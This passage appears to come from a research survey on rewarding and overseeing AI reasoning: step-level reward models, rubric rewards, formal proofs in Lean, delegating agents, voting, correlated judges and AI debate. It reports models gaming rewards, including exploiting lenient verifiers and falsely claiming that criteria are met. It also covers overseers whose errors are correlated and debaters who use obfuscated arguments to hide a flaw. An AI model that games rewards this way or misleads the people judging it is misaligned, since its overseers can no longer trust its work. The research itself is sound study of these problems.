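Lightman and colleagues used harder problems and far more labels. People marked each step as positive, negative or neutral and stopped at the first mistake, which produced about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. The researchers then trained a version of GPT-4 to predict these labels. This model, called a process reward model, scores a solution by multiplying together its estimated probabilities that each step is correct. Steps with estimates of 0.99, 0.98, 0.30 and 0.95 give a score of about 0.28, so one doubtful step gives the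 whole solution a low score.

Labelers' time was the main expense, so the researchers mostly showed them wrong solutions that the current reward model rated highly. In a simulation with smaller models, labels on solutions chosen this way were about 2.6 times as useful as labels on solutions chosen at random.

The process reward model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of test problems. On recent science and mathematics exams, it picked a correct solution out of 100 for 72.9% of problems, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on outcomes and 61.3% for a majority vote. The two reward models were trained on different solutions, so the researchers also compared the two methods on identical solutions, using labels from their best process reward model instead of from humans. Training on step labels gave better results than training on outcomes at every amount of data.

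However, these reward models were used only to choose between finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. Training that model to score well on its steps would have given it an incentive to find steps that merely looked right.

### Why reasoning models learned from final answers

Two years later, DeepSeek took the opposite approach and trained its model on final answers, which raised its accuracy on the AIME, a math competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%. For reasoning tasks, the team avoided learned reward models, whether they scored final answers or individual steps, because the model found ways to exploit them in large-scale training. Retraining the reward model would also have taken a lot of compute. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the team had tried process reward models early on but dropped them because it was hard to define a single step in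 general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct.

Step labels from people are also expensive. A cheaper method is to restart the model from a given step many times and count how often it reaches the right answer. But *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that this measures whether a step can lead to the right answer, not whether the step is true. A false remark that the rest of the solution never uses could get an excellent label. Labels made automatically can be worse than those from people or language models, according to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026).

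Training on final answers has an obvious limit, which is that a proof doesn't have one. For proofs written in ordinary language, DeepSeek therefore returned to a learned judge, as Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe. Their verifier reads a proof, lists its flaws and gives it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. At first, its reward depended only on how close its score came to an expert's:

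reward = 1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

The verifier could still be rewarded for giving a bad proof the right score while reporting flaws that weren't there. The researchers therefore trained another model to check whether the reported flaws were real, and made the verifier's reward depend on this check too. The quality of the verifier's reports, as rated by this second model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores were no less accurate.

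The model that writes the proofs also has to assess its own work, and gets a separate reward for each part. Leaving aside a check on the format, the total is

R = 0.76 × (score of the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-assessment)

A model that writes a worthless proof can earn a reward of 0.24 if it accurately explains the proof's flaws, but it earns nothing if it claims the proof is perfect. The finished system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, so a learned judge can be good enough to use for training, at least in mathematics.

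### How well models check steps

Judging individual steps is hard. Pandit and colleagues had experts spend over 500 hours labelling 1,860 steps in 200 solutions to olympiad-level problems. A step counted as wrong if it was unjustified or relied on an earlier mistake. To score each verifier, they averaged its accuracy on correct steps and its accuracy on wrong ones, so guessing scores about 50%. GPT-5 scored 86.5%, but a large process reward model that had led an earlier benchmark scored only 55.8%. The weaker verifiers accepted nearly every step.

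An average over steps can mislead. In the same data, Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only four of its 72 solutions were right at every step.

More recent verifiers do better, partly by being strict. On a small set of difficult research-level proofs, the step-checking agent in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) rejected every invalid proof and failed to verify only three valid ones. The verifier in *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) reads each proof eight times and accepts it only if it finds no fault in any reading. It was clearly better than GPT-5.5 at telling good proofs from bad ones.

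Strict verifiers are also safer in training. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a small model against step verifiers with known errors, on tasks where a program could determine the truth exactly. The model exploited the lenient verifiers, whereas the harsh ones only weakened the training signal. This makes sense because reinforcement learning strengthens any behavior that is wrongly rewarded, while wrongly withholding a reward only slows learning. The experiment covered one narrow family of tasks, so the size of the effect may differ on others.

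### Process supervision as a safety measure

Safety researchers had wanted process supervision for reasons unrelated to mathematics scores. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) compares it to engineers' reasoning about the James Webb Space Telescope. They expected the telescope to work because they understood its parts and how they fitted together, even though there were no earlier launches to learn from. Ought thought AI could help in the same way with forecasts over decades or with government policy, where results come too late to train on.

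The other argument is that process supervision removes much of the incentive to game a measured result. If reviewers reward each step based on whether it makes sense, a model that tampers with a sensor gets no extra reward when the sensor later gives a high reading. The model is rewarded for tampering only if a reviewer approves of that step.

Rewarding each subtask separately requires people to divide the work into steps that make sense on their own, a problem Ought equates with factored cognition. Ought's example divides a review of whether iron supplements help someone into clarifying the question, finding studies, checking each one for bias and combining the results. A person can judge any of these steps without knowing whether the supplements will eventually help.

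Ought conceded that training on results has a built-in advantage. Starting from any sensible division, developers can almost always improve a chosen measure by adjusting all the parts together. The parts then gradually stop doing the jobs they were given, and nobody can understand them separately any more. This had happened in both image recognition and language processing.

Process supervision had made Lightman and colleagues' system both easier to understand and more accurate, so they hoped that this conflict might disappear. DeepSeek's experience suggests that it hasn't. Most process reward models also differ from Ought's proposal, because they only predict what a person who understands a step would say, while that person can explain why the step is right. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model trained directly on those predictions can exploit their systematic errors, and so game the steps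 instead of the result.

### Turning criteria into a reward

Much work has neither a final answer nor clear steps, but developers can still divide its evaluation with a rubric. PaperBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, used this method to grade AI agents that tried to replicate 20 machine learning papers from scratch. Nobody can fairly grade a whole replication at a glance, so the benchmark's designers worked with each paper's authors to split it into a tree of requirements. The trees have 8,316 leaves in total. For one leaf, a grader might check whether the code implements a certain step, whether it ran, or whether the results match a trend in the paper.

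Each leaf requirement passes or fails, and each higher requirement gets the weighted average of the scores directly below it. Suppose the code has a weight of 3 and the results a weight of 1. An agent that scores 80% on the code and zero on the results gets 60% overall, even though it reproduced none of the paper's findings. Such a score is useful for measuring partial progress but risky as a reward if people want the results.

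Rubrics can supply rewards in the same way. For each request, someone or some model writes a list of criteria with weights, and a model judges whether the answer meets each one. The reward is

R = (weight of the criteria met) / (total weight)

An answer that meets criteria with weights of 5 and 2 but misses one with a weight of 3 earns 0.7. An unwanted property can also have a weight, which the answer earns by avoiding that property.

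In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested how reliable such rewards remain when a model trains on them. They trained a small model to answer medical and scientific questions, with either a weak or a strong judge applying the rubrics. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met and showed the corresponding answers to three frontier models.

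With the weak judge, the reward kept rising while the scores from the frontier models levelled off. On medical questions, all three frontier models rejected 39% of the newly credited criteria early in training and 65% by the end. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The two judges made the same kinds of mistake. Often a criterion required two things, such as a drug and its dose, and the judge accepted an answer with only one. The judges also accepted answers that covered the right topic without making the required claim, or that left the judge to infer something unstated.

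A better judge therefore fixes much of the problem, but it can't fix what the rubric leaves out. The researchers compared the model's answers before and after it was trained on medical questions with the strong judge. The frontier models preferred the answers from after training on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the answers from before training on 78.4% when they judged the answers as a whole.

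| Quality, rated from 1 to 7 without the rubric | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% was for avoiding something. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. The model learned to write long answers that covered everything, and the number of false claims rose with the answers' length. The judges' dislike of long answers may explain some of the drop in overall quality, but not the increase in false claims.

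Models can also exploit the judge more crudely. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model trained on rubric scores increasingly wrote that its answer satisfied the criteria, even when it had left out the derivation that the question asked for. Eventually all eight of its attempts got full marks on 41.2% of the questions. The rubric scores then gave little training signal on those questions, because they no longer separated good attempts from bad ones. The exploit became clear when the answers were regraded by a judge that had to quote supporting text and ignored bare claims of success.

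Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in a judge to see when a model began to exploit each one. In ordinary training runs, several of a judge's weaknesses are usually mixed together. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a second, stronger judge to grade the model every 20 steps and detect this exploitation. Both approaches can show that a reward has gone wrong, but a second judge that uses the same rubric also overlooks whatever the rubric leaves out.

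### Lemmas that a program can check

In formal mathematics, a program can check with certainty whether each subtask was done correctly. Lean is a programming language in which people and models write theorems and proofs, and its proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. A proof can temporarily contain gaps, marked with the word "sorry".

Suppose the theorem is that 6 divides n³ − n for every whole number n. A model can state two lemmas, that 2 divides n³ − n and that 3 divides it, and leave both unproved. It then writes the last step, that a number divisible by both 2 and 3 is divisible by 6. Lean can check this step before anyone has proved either lemma. If a model tries to prove divisibility by 12 from divisibility by 2 and by 6, Lean will reject the last step, because 6 is divisible by both 2 and 6 but not by 12.

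DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (2025) used this to generate training data. A large general model sketched a proof and stated the lemmas, and a much smaller model searched for a proof of each one. Once it had proved them all, their proofs were combined into a complete proof of the original theorem, which became a training example for a single prover. The lemmas also served as easier practice problems. In the next stage, the prover attempted whole theorems and was rewarded when Lean accepted its proof. Early in that stage, the developers also rewarded it for keeping the planned lemmas in its final proof.

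Dividing a proof in Lean avoids the main weakness of dividing a database query or an essay, which is that correct parts can fail to support the whole. Lean checks both the parts and how they fit together. The remaining risk is that the formal theorem doesn't mean what people intended, which Lean can't check.

But knowing for certain whether a lemma is true isn't enough to decide how much credit it deserves. The lemma "2 divides 4" is true but doesn't help prove the theorem. If a model earned a reward for every lemma it proved, it could collect rewards by proving thousands like this. A failed search for a proof is also ambiguous, because the lemma may be false or just hard to prove. *VeriLogic* (2026), which trains models on logic problems with Lean's help, counts only a complete proof as success and uses Lean's error messages to guide further attempts. If the attempts run out, it doesn't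 treat the statement as undecidable from the given facts.

Researchers are trying to extend this certainty to other work. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses Lean to label the steps of proofs written in ordinary language, so that a verifier can learn from the labels. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) has a program check that each operation in a solution produces the kind of output declared for it. Such a check is hard to fool but may be shallow. For example, it can confirm that an operation returned a distance in kilometres without showing that the distance is the right one.

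### Rewarding agents that delegate

Agents that hand work to copies of themselves invent their subtasks as they go, so nobody can write the tests in advance. Gandhi and colleagues give each copy its own reward anyway. If s is the success of an agent's own task, from 0 to 1, its reward is

R = s + λ × (average s of the agents it delegated to)

The second term is a bonus for delegating tasks that succeed, and λ sets its size. A program measures success where possible, and otherwise a model judges it. For two of their three benchmarks, the researchers set λ to zero because the agents already delegated enough.

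They tested the separate rewards on a crafting game, in which making one item may require making several others first. The system solved 89% of test tasks when each agent received its own reward, compared with 79% when every agent received the reward of the agent at the top. Deeper levels of the tree usually contain more agents, so they also gave each level equal total weight in training. Without this weighting, success fell from 89% to 75%.

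In one run, the researchers based the bonus on the number of successful subtasks instead of their average success. The agents began launching many easy, unnecessary subtasks, and after 40 training steps their success on the real tasks collapsed. Using the average removes the reward for quantity, but an agent can still raise its average by delegating only easy work.

A pass or fail is also a poor measure of how well an agent did its job. In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, the parent therefore writes a short list of weighted criteria for each subtask. It has to fix them before the child starts, so that it can't adjust them to suit what the child produces. Afterwards, another copy of the same model scores the work on each criterion. The child's reward is the weighted average of these scores, or zero if it doesn't finish.

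This creates a new opportunity for gaming, because one model now writes the criteria, does the work and grades it. If the model also learned to write criteria from the reward for the task, it could drift toward vague criteria and high grades without doing better work. The researchers therefore train the writing of criteria separately. They run the same subtask several times, have a program or an outside model decide which attempts succeeded, and penalise criteria that fail to rank successes above failures. For a successful attempt with score a and a failed one with score b, the penalty is

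max(0, δ − a + b)

where δ is the margin they want between the two. With a margin of 0.2, scores of 0.7 and 0.3 bring no penalty, while 0.7 and 0.6 bring a penalty of 0.1. Lax criteria that give both attempts full marks bring a penalty of 0.2, so inflating every score doesn't pay.

Agents also get a reward for deciding to delegate. If the whole task succeeds, the reward for each delegation is the fraction of the tree's leaves that descend from it. If the task fails, the reward is zero. For example, in a successful tree with ten leaves, delegating a subtask that leads to six of them earns 0.6. This discourages agents from delegating trivial subtasks, but it would also give full credit to an agent that passed its entire task unchanged to one child.

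The table compares versions of this method with the one from Gandhi and colleagues. The second benchmark is a text game in which agents share an environment and have to coordinate.

| Reward for each subtask | Crafting game | Coordination game | Hardest coordination tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail, as in Gandhi and colleagues | 68.9% | 51.9% | 3.0% |
| Criteria, without training to write them | 72.3% | 51.1% | 9.3% |
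| Criteria, with training to write them | 74.8% | 60.3% | 5.4% |
| The same, plus a reward for delegating | 74.3% | 65.1% | 22.9% |

Learning to write criteria produced the clearest gain and also reduced calls to the outside judge. On the coordination game, the full method made about 36,000 calls during training, compared with 148,000 for pass-or-fail rewards. Rewarding delegation helped only on the coordination game, so there is less evidence that dividing a task always needs its own reward. Rewarding criteria for spreading scores widely lowered success on the crafting game to 65.8%, because widely spread scores can just as easily rank failures above successes.

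All these results come from one small model playing two artificial games, and in both, a program can check whether the whole task succeeded.

### A trip on which every subtask succeeds

A task can fail as a whole even when each of its parts is scored honestly and accurately. Suppose an agent has to book a flight to London and a hotel room for the night before a meeting. It delegates each booking to a child agent and gives each child two weighted criteria.

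| Subtask | Criteria and weights | What the child books | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight | Arrives the day before (0.6), costs at most £150 (0.4) | Lands at Stansted at 23:15, £90 | 1.0 |
| Hotel | Within a short walk of the meeting (0.6), costs at most £250 (0.4) | Five minutes away, £180, reception closes at midnight | 1.0 |

Stansted is well outside the city. The traveller reaches the hotel long after midnight and can't get in, so the trip fails. With the bonus from Gandhi and colleagues set at 0.4, the top agent would still earn 0.4. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* would give the top agent and both delegations nothing, but each child would get the maximum reward of 1. If one of three other attempts at the same trip had succeeded, each child's reward would be compared with an average of 1/3, and training would make the children's bookings more likely.

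The children did what the parent asked, so the fault lies in the parent's criteria, which don't connect the landing time with the hotel's opening hours. Training the parent to write better criteria may not help, because that training compares successful and failed attempts at the same subtask. An earlier flight at the same price would count as a success just like the late one, so the parent would learn nothing from comparing them.

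The parent can still learn from the failed trip. Over many attempts, asking for a flight that lands by early evening will lead to more successful trips, so training will favour it. But this brings back the problem of learning from one score at the end, and it works only because somebody can tell that the traveller was locked out. An official choosing between two transit designs would have to wait ten years to find out whether the choice was a good one.

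## How do small errors add up across many subtasks?

The trip to London failed even though both bookings met their criteria. A divided task can also fail simply because one of its many steps is wrong.

Suppose a task has n steps that must all be right, and a worker gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The worker then gets the whole task right with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, that is about 37% for 100 steps and less than one in 20,000 for 1,000 steps.

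The formula also gives the longest task that a worker can finish with a chosen chance of success, s. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives this length as ln s / ln p. For a 50% chance of success, the length is 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 steps at 99.9%. The same improvement in accuracy would raise the score on a test of single questions by less than one percentage point.

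Voting can have a similar effect without a better worker. Suppose three workers, each wrong about 1% of the time, try every step and the majority answer counts. If their mistakes are independent, at least two of them fail on the same step only about 0.03% of the time. But if half of each worker's errors come from something about the step that misleads all three at once, voting can't correct that half.

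| Method | One step right | All 100 steps right |
|---|---|---|
| One try | 99% | 37% |
| Majority of three, independent errors | 99.97% | 97% |
| Majority of three, half of the errors shared | 99.49% | 60% |
| Any number of votes, half of the errors shared | At most 99.5% | At most 61% |

These figures apply when a single mistake ruins the result. In other tasks, later workers notice and repair mistakes, as members of the programming crowds did when they rewrote each other's code.

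### GPT-3 and nested brackets

An early test by the research group EleutherAI shows how quickly accuracy can fall. GPT-3 evaluated arithmetic expressions with nested brackets, either directly, giving only the answer, or step by step, for example by rewriting 6 × (5 × 2 − 3) − 9 as 6 × (10 − 3) − 9, then as 6 × 7 − 9, and finally as 33. A harder version defined each function by two calls to a simpler function, so the number of values to find doubled with every level.

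| Depth | Nested, step by step | Nested, direct | Branching, divided | Branching, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 15% | 22% | 3% |
| 2 | 39% | 4% | 6% | 1% |
| 3 | 17% | 2% | 1% | 0% |

Dividing the work helped at every depth, and on nested expressions it went from being about four times as accurate as answering directly to about eleven times as accurate. Extra computation alone doesn't explain this, since GPT-3 did slightly worse when the researchers padded the direct prompt with spaces to give the model as many processing steps as it had when the work was divided.

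If each new level had been as reliable as the first, accuracy would have fallen to 44% at depth 2 and 29% at depth 3. It fell faster because the steps became harder. At depth 3, 46% of responses had unbalanced brackets, missing steps or similar faults, compared with 4.5% at depth 1. On mathematical word problems with five possible answers, GPT-3 scored about 22%, close to guessing, with or without worked steps. EleutherAI suggested that the worked steps still left out large conceptual leaps.

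A model's own mistakes can also make later steps less reliable. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Qwen3-32B almost never failed on the first turn, but by turn 15 the chance that it had made no mistakes was below 50%. If it had been 99% accurate on every turn, that chance would have been 86%. When the researchers inserted wrong totals into the conversation, models made more mistakes afterwards.

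*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) found a similar pattern in reasoning traces, with an error rate of 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after a wrong one. Reasoning models largely avoided the problem in Sinha and colleagues' test, and GPT-5 carried out more than 2,100 steps in a single response. Giving each step a fresh context also avoids the problem, because the model never sees its earlier mistakes.

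### A million moves without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) combined fresh contexts with voting. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle where a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

For each move, the system called GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, and showed it the strategy, the previous move and the current position. The model returned the next move and the new position. The system kept asking until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability p and only one wrong answer competes, the right answer wins with probability

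1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

At p = 99%, a lead of three votes on every move would give a 34% chance of solving the whole puzzle, and a lead of four would give 99%. The lead needed grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs only a few more votes per step. GPT-4.1 mini's error rate was below 1%, and with a lead of three the system made every move correctly.

Several features of the puzzle made this possible. The prompt contained the full strategy, so nobody had to work out how to divide the task. Each move required only the current position and the previous move as context. Each move had exactly one correct answer, so a program could count matching votes. The researchers knew these answers, so they could measure error rates in advance.

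The model also rarely made the same errors from one run to the next. In two test runs on the same 10,000 moves, it got no move wrong both times. At about one error per 1,000 moves, each run would contain about ten errors. If half of those had been shared, about five moves would have gone wrong in both runs.

In the full run, the model sometimes made the same error in several answers to the same step. To reduce these shared errors, the system discarded answers that were very long or badly formatted, which tended to come from confused reasoning. One move still took 18 votes to decide. In the published wrong answers, the model had misread which disk was on top of a peg and proposed the same illegal move. But it recorded the resulting position in two different ways, so the votes for that move were split between two answers.

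Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program can solve the puzzle and that they tested only whether models can carry out a known plan. In a preliminary experiment, models also proposed and voted on ways to split multiplication problems into subtasks. With enough votes, the system solved every five-digit problem and about 95% of six-digit ones. This experiment is a little closer to what factored cognition requires, though multiplication is easy to split up.

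### When the majority is wrong

Voting helps only if the right answer is the most common one. If a model gets a step right 40% of the time and otherwise always makes the same mistake, sampling until one answer leads by three votes lowers the chance of accepting the right answer to 23%, and requiring a lead of ten lowers it to 2%.

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested models on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of pieces swap places. The models received the strategy, and the puzzle takes only 255 moves with 15 pieces on each side. With voting on single moves, GPT-5.2 solved 96% of attempts with 16 pieces a side but none with 15. Most moves were easy, but with 15 pieces it got a few of them wrong more than half the time, and one such move is enough to stop the whole attempt.

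Their remedy restores some of the model's context. When the votes on a move disagree, the model plans eight moves ahead from both the current position and an earlier one, and may notice that a bad move leads to trouble. This raised GPT-5.2's success rate with 15 pieces from 0% to 100%. But if the first votes all agree on a wrong move, the system accepts it without looking ahead.

The hard moves differed between models, so Pushkin and Abbé suggest combining several models. This may work less well for judging. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had said. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the number of independent votes they are worth is roughly

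k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, and adding more similar judges could not raise that above 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as its best member's accuracy, whereas independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Some of these errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, but an overseer who relied on the panel's agreement would still be too confident.

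Choosing more varied judges may not help much either. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers accept the same false claim. If each accepts a share p of false claims and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept

p² + ρ × p(1 − p)

Suppose each checker accepts 20% of false claims. Both accept 4% of false claims if their errors are independent, 8.2% if the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.26, and 9.8% if it is 0.36. Simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity had error correlations of 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. Switching from same-family to different-family pairs reduced the measured rate of shared errors only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier the rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Making a checker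 more accurate may therefore help more than making it more different from the other.

Better models may also have more errors in common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found higher error correlations among more accurate models. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026), all 67 models tested failed on the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, so no method that picks one of their answers could score above about 95% on the full set.

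### Ten papers and one assumption

Each step in the Towers of Hanoi is either right or wrong, but many other subtasks produce uncertain judgments. Bowkis and colleagues argue that combining such judgments can lead to a badly overconfident conclusion, even if each judgment is sound.

Their example is deciding whether a new AI is scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden objective. Ten research papers each provide some evidence that it isn't, but all may rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave. To illustrate how much this matters with invented numbers, suppose the chance of scheming is 50% before anyone reads the papers. If a paper's theory is right, a scheming AI is half as likely as a harmless one to produce the reassuring result. There is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, in which case both are equally likely to produce it.

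If each paper relies on a different theory, and the theories are right or wrong independently, the ten results together lower the estimated chance of scheming to about 0.25%. If all ten rely on the same theory, the estimate is still about 9%, and more papers of the same kind would hardly lower it. Each paper can state its own uncertainty correctly in both cases, so checking the papers one at a time won't reveal a mistake made in combining their results.

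Papers can share assumptions, methods, reviewers' biases or, when AI agents write them, an underlying model. Some of these links are easy to spot, such as a shared technique, but others may be unknown. Checking pairs of papers isn't always enough, because a group can be linked even when no two of its members are. Relying on a few key papers would simplify the problem, but it would require trusting whoever selected them.

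Bowkis and colleagues also point out that dividing a fuzzy task often produces fuzzy subtasks. One subtask might be to decide how much an experiment on a specially trained model reveals about the new AI. Experts may disagree about the answer, but iterated amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling assume that a person can judge each subtask correctly.

They think decomposition remains useful as long as each subtask is easier to judge than the original task, though they consider it an open question how often this holds. The method also has to model how the subtasks' uncertainties are related. Even if errors are independent, making each subtask somewhat easier may not be enough. Suppose people judge the original task correctly 60% of the time, and it splits into ten subtasks that all have to be right. To do equally well, people must judge each subtask correctly 95% of the time.

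### When nobody checks the whole

Workers can also miss a mistake because checking for it isn't part of anyone's subtask. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of nine copies of the same model. A manager divided a programming job into eight parts, one for each coder. The coders could not message each other, but they shared a workspace, so any of them could have run the finished program.

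In one job, the program had to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for those of single agents. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for two other models.

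The researchers attribute much of this gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which members of a group do less about a problem than each would do alone. They used a model to check the transcripts for whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed that it missed patients and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often. On average, at least one agent noticed missed patients in 27% of team runs. Differences in these behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap, but the researchers didn't experimentally control the behaviours, so this doesn't prove that the differences caused the gap.

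In a second job, agents built a news recommender that had to balance popularity against misinformation. The table shows how many percentage points each arrangement gained over the ordinary team, averaged across five Claude models.

| Arrangement | Sepsis cases caught | Recommended articles free of misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | +24 | +12 |
| Team with a group chat | +13 | +4 |
| Team with a safety lead | +26 | +2 |
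| Team with a safety document | +15 | +5 |
| Team with both lead and document | +32 | +9 |

The safety lead was a coder responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed to change any file. The manager wrote the safety document before dividing the job, and every coder received it. Using both was the most reliable remedy. The document hardly changed how often agents tested the program or noticed harm, so it probably worked by making each coder more cautious.

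Having agents review each other's parts did not reliably help, even when the researchers told them to consider the safety of the whole system. Neither did telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety. These results are a warning for any scheme that relies on many workers each checking a piece. Workers in Ought's trees could not have checked the whole.

Diffusion of responsibility explained much less of the gap on the recommender, about 16%, and that estimate was not statistically significant. A safety lead could also run both programs on labelled examples and count the failures. A third set of tasks, writing consulting proposals, couldn't be checked this way. On those tasks, an independent ethics lead raised the Opus 4.1 teams' ethical compliance scores above the single agent's, but another Claude model assigned the scores using a rubric.

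## Can a decomposition hide its own flaw?

The coding teams missed harmful behaviour partly because no agent was assigned to look for it. Debate assigns that job to a second AI, which is rewarded for exposing mistakes in the first AI's answer.

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the debate method in 2018. The opponent disputes one supporting claim after another until the remaining dispute is small enough for a person to judge, and whoever wins it wins the debate.

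*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in which one AI writes a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer objects that one function returns a wrong value. The first AI defends the function by tracing through it, and the reviewer disputes a step that calls a software library. Eventually they disagree only about which version of the library is installed, which a person can look up without understanding the program.

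The opponent chooses which claims to dispute, so the method depends on the opponent being able to tell which claim is false.

### Debates about physics

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes tests of debate on physics questions, with people as both debaters and judges. The judges had to pass a critical reasoning test but get at least one easy physics question wrong, so they were unlikely to be able to work out the answers themselves.

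The researchers found ways to counter several dishonest tactics. For example, a debater could use a vague term and decide later what it meant. The rules therefore let the opponent question a copy of the debater that did not know how the debate had continued. Since people can't be copied, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate could answer instead.

Barnes and Christiano had no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments. A debater defending a wrong answer could build a long argument in which almost every step was right and neither side knew which step was wrong. The honest debater knew that the conclusion was false, so some step had to be flawed, but could only say that any particular step had a small chance of being the flawed one. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a debater could build such an argument for every physics question they were studying. In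 their examples, the flaw seemed hard to find without looking at every step.

Their recipe is to support the answer with a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. The debater then defends the subclaim in the same way. A version in formal logic shows why this hides the flaw so well. Suppose a debater wants to prove a false statement, F. The debater picks another statement, A, that has a 50% chance of being true, and makes two claims:

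1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Together these imply F. If A is false, the first claim is false and the second is true, because in formal logic an "if" statement counts as true whenever its condition is false. If A is true, only the second claim is false. Either way, exactly one claim is false, and nobody knows which.

The debater can split each claim again using a new 50-50 statement. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims and still exactly one is false, so each looks 99.9% likely to be true. Someone checking them in random order would have to check 512 to have an even chance of finding the false one.

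### A number with no factors

Barnes and Christiano also give an example about prime numbers, which can be illustrated with a small number such as 91. If a number n above 2 is prime, dividing 2ⁿ⁻¹ by n leaves a remainder of 1. For 91 the remainder is 64, so 91 is not prime, but the calculation doesn't reveal its factors, 7 and 13. Similar tests are fast even for numbers with hundreds of digits, while factoring such numbers can be so hard that a widely used form of encryption relies on the difficulty.

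Suppose a dishonest debater says that 91 is prime and supports this with two claims:

1. No number from 2 to 5 divides 91.
2. No number from 6 to 9 divides 91.

The search can stop at 9 because if 91 has factors other than 1 and itself, one of them must be below its square root, which is about 9.5. The honest debater disputes the second claim. The dishonest debater splits it into a claim about 6 to 7 and a claim about 8 to 9, and the honest debater disputes the first of these. Soon the judge divides 91 by 7 and finds no remainder.

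The honest debater can win here by trying all the numbers beforehand. Barnes and Christiano's example instead uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge. Both debaters can run a test that shows it isn't prime, but the honest debater would have to know a factor to pick the right range every time. It takes about 1,000 halvings to get down to a single number, so a debater who guesses each time has less than one chance in 10³⁰⁰ of reaching a factor. After one wrong guess, the judge ends up checking a number that doesn't divide RSA-2048, and the dishonest debater wins.

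### Why a long honest argument looks the same

An honest debater could argue that RSA-2048 is not prime by giving the result of a test and a long proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater could reply that the proof must contain a mistake that is hard to find. An honest debater says the same about an obfuscated argument, so in both cases the judge sees a long argument that only one side trusts. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument is right, but so is almost every step in the dishonest one.

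In the prime number example, the honest debater might persuade the judge that a mistake in the proof would be much easier to find than a factor, so Barnes and Christiano doubted that this example would cause trouble in practice. Such an argument is harder to make in physics. An expert who has solved many problems may feel that an opponent's approach makes things needlessly messy, but may be unable to justify this to someone without that experience.

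An honest argument can be long, depend on every step holding, and differ from how the debater really reached the conclusion, so these features don't show that an argument is dishonest. An expert who relies on intuition has to replace it with steps a layperson can follow, and there may be a great many. Two honest physics arguments already had around 30 claims each when less than half of the tree had been written out. The two sides' probabilities for the claims at the ends of the branches differed by a few percentage points at most, such as 100% against 96%. To side with the honest debater, a judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

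One solution is to make debaters write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. The opponent can then search every step for a mistake. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen et al., 2024) takes this approach and shows that an honest debater can win with a manageable amount of computation, even against a much more powerful liar. The approach only helps if the whole argument is short enough to write down.

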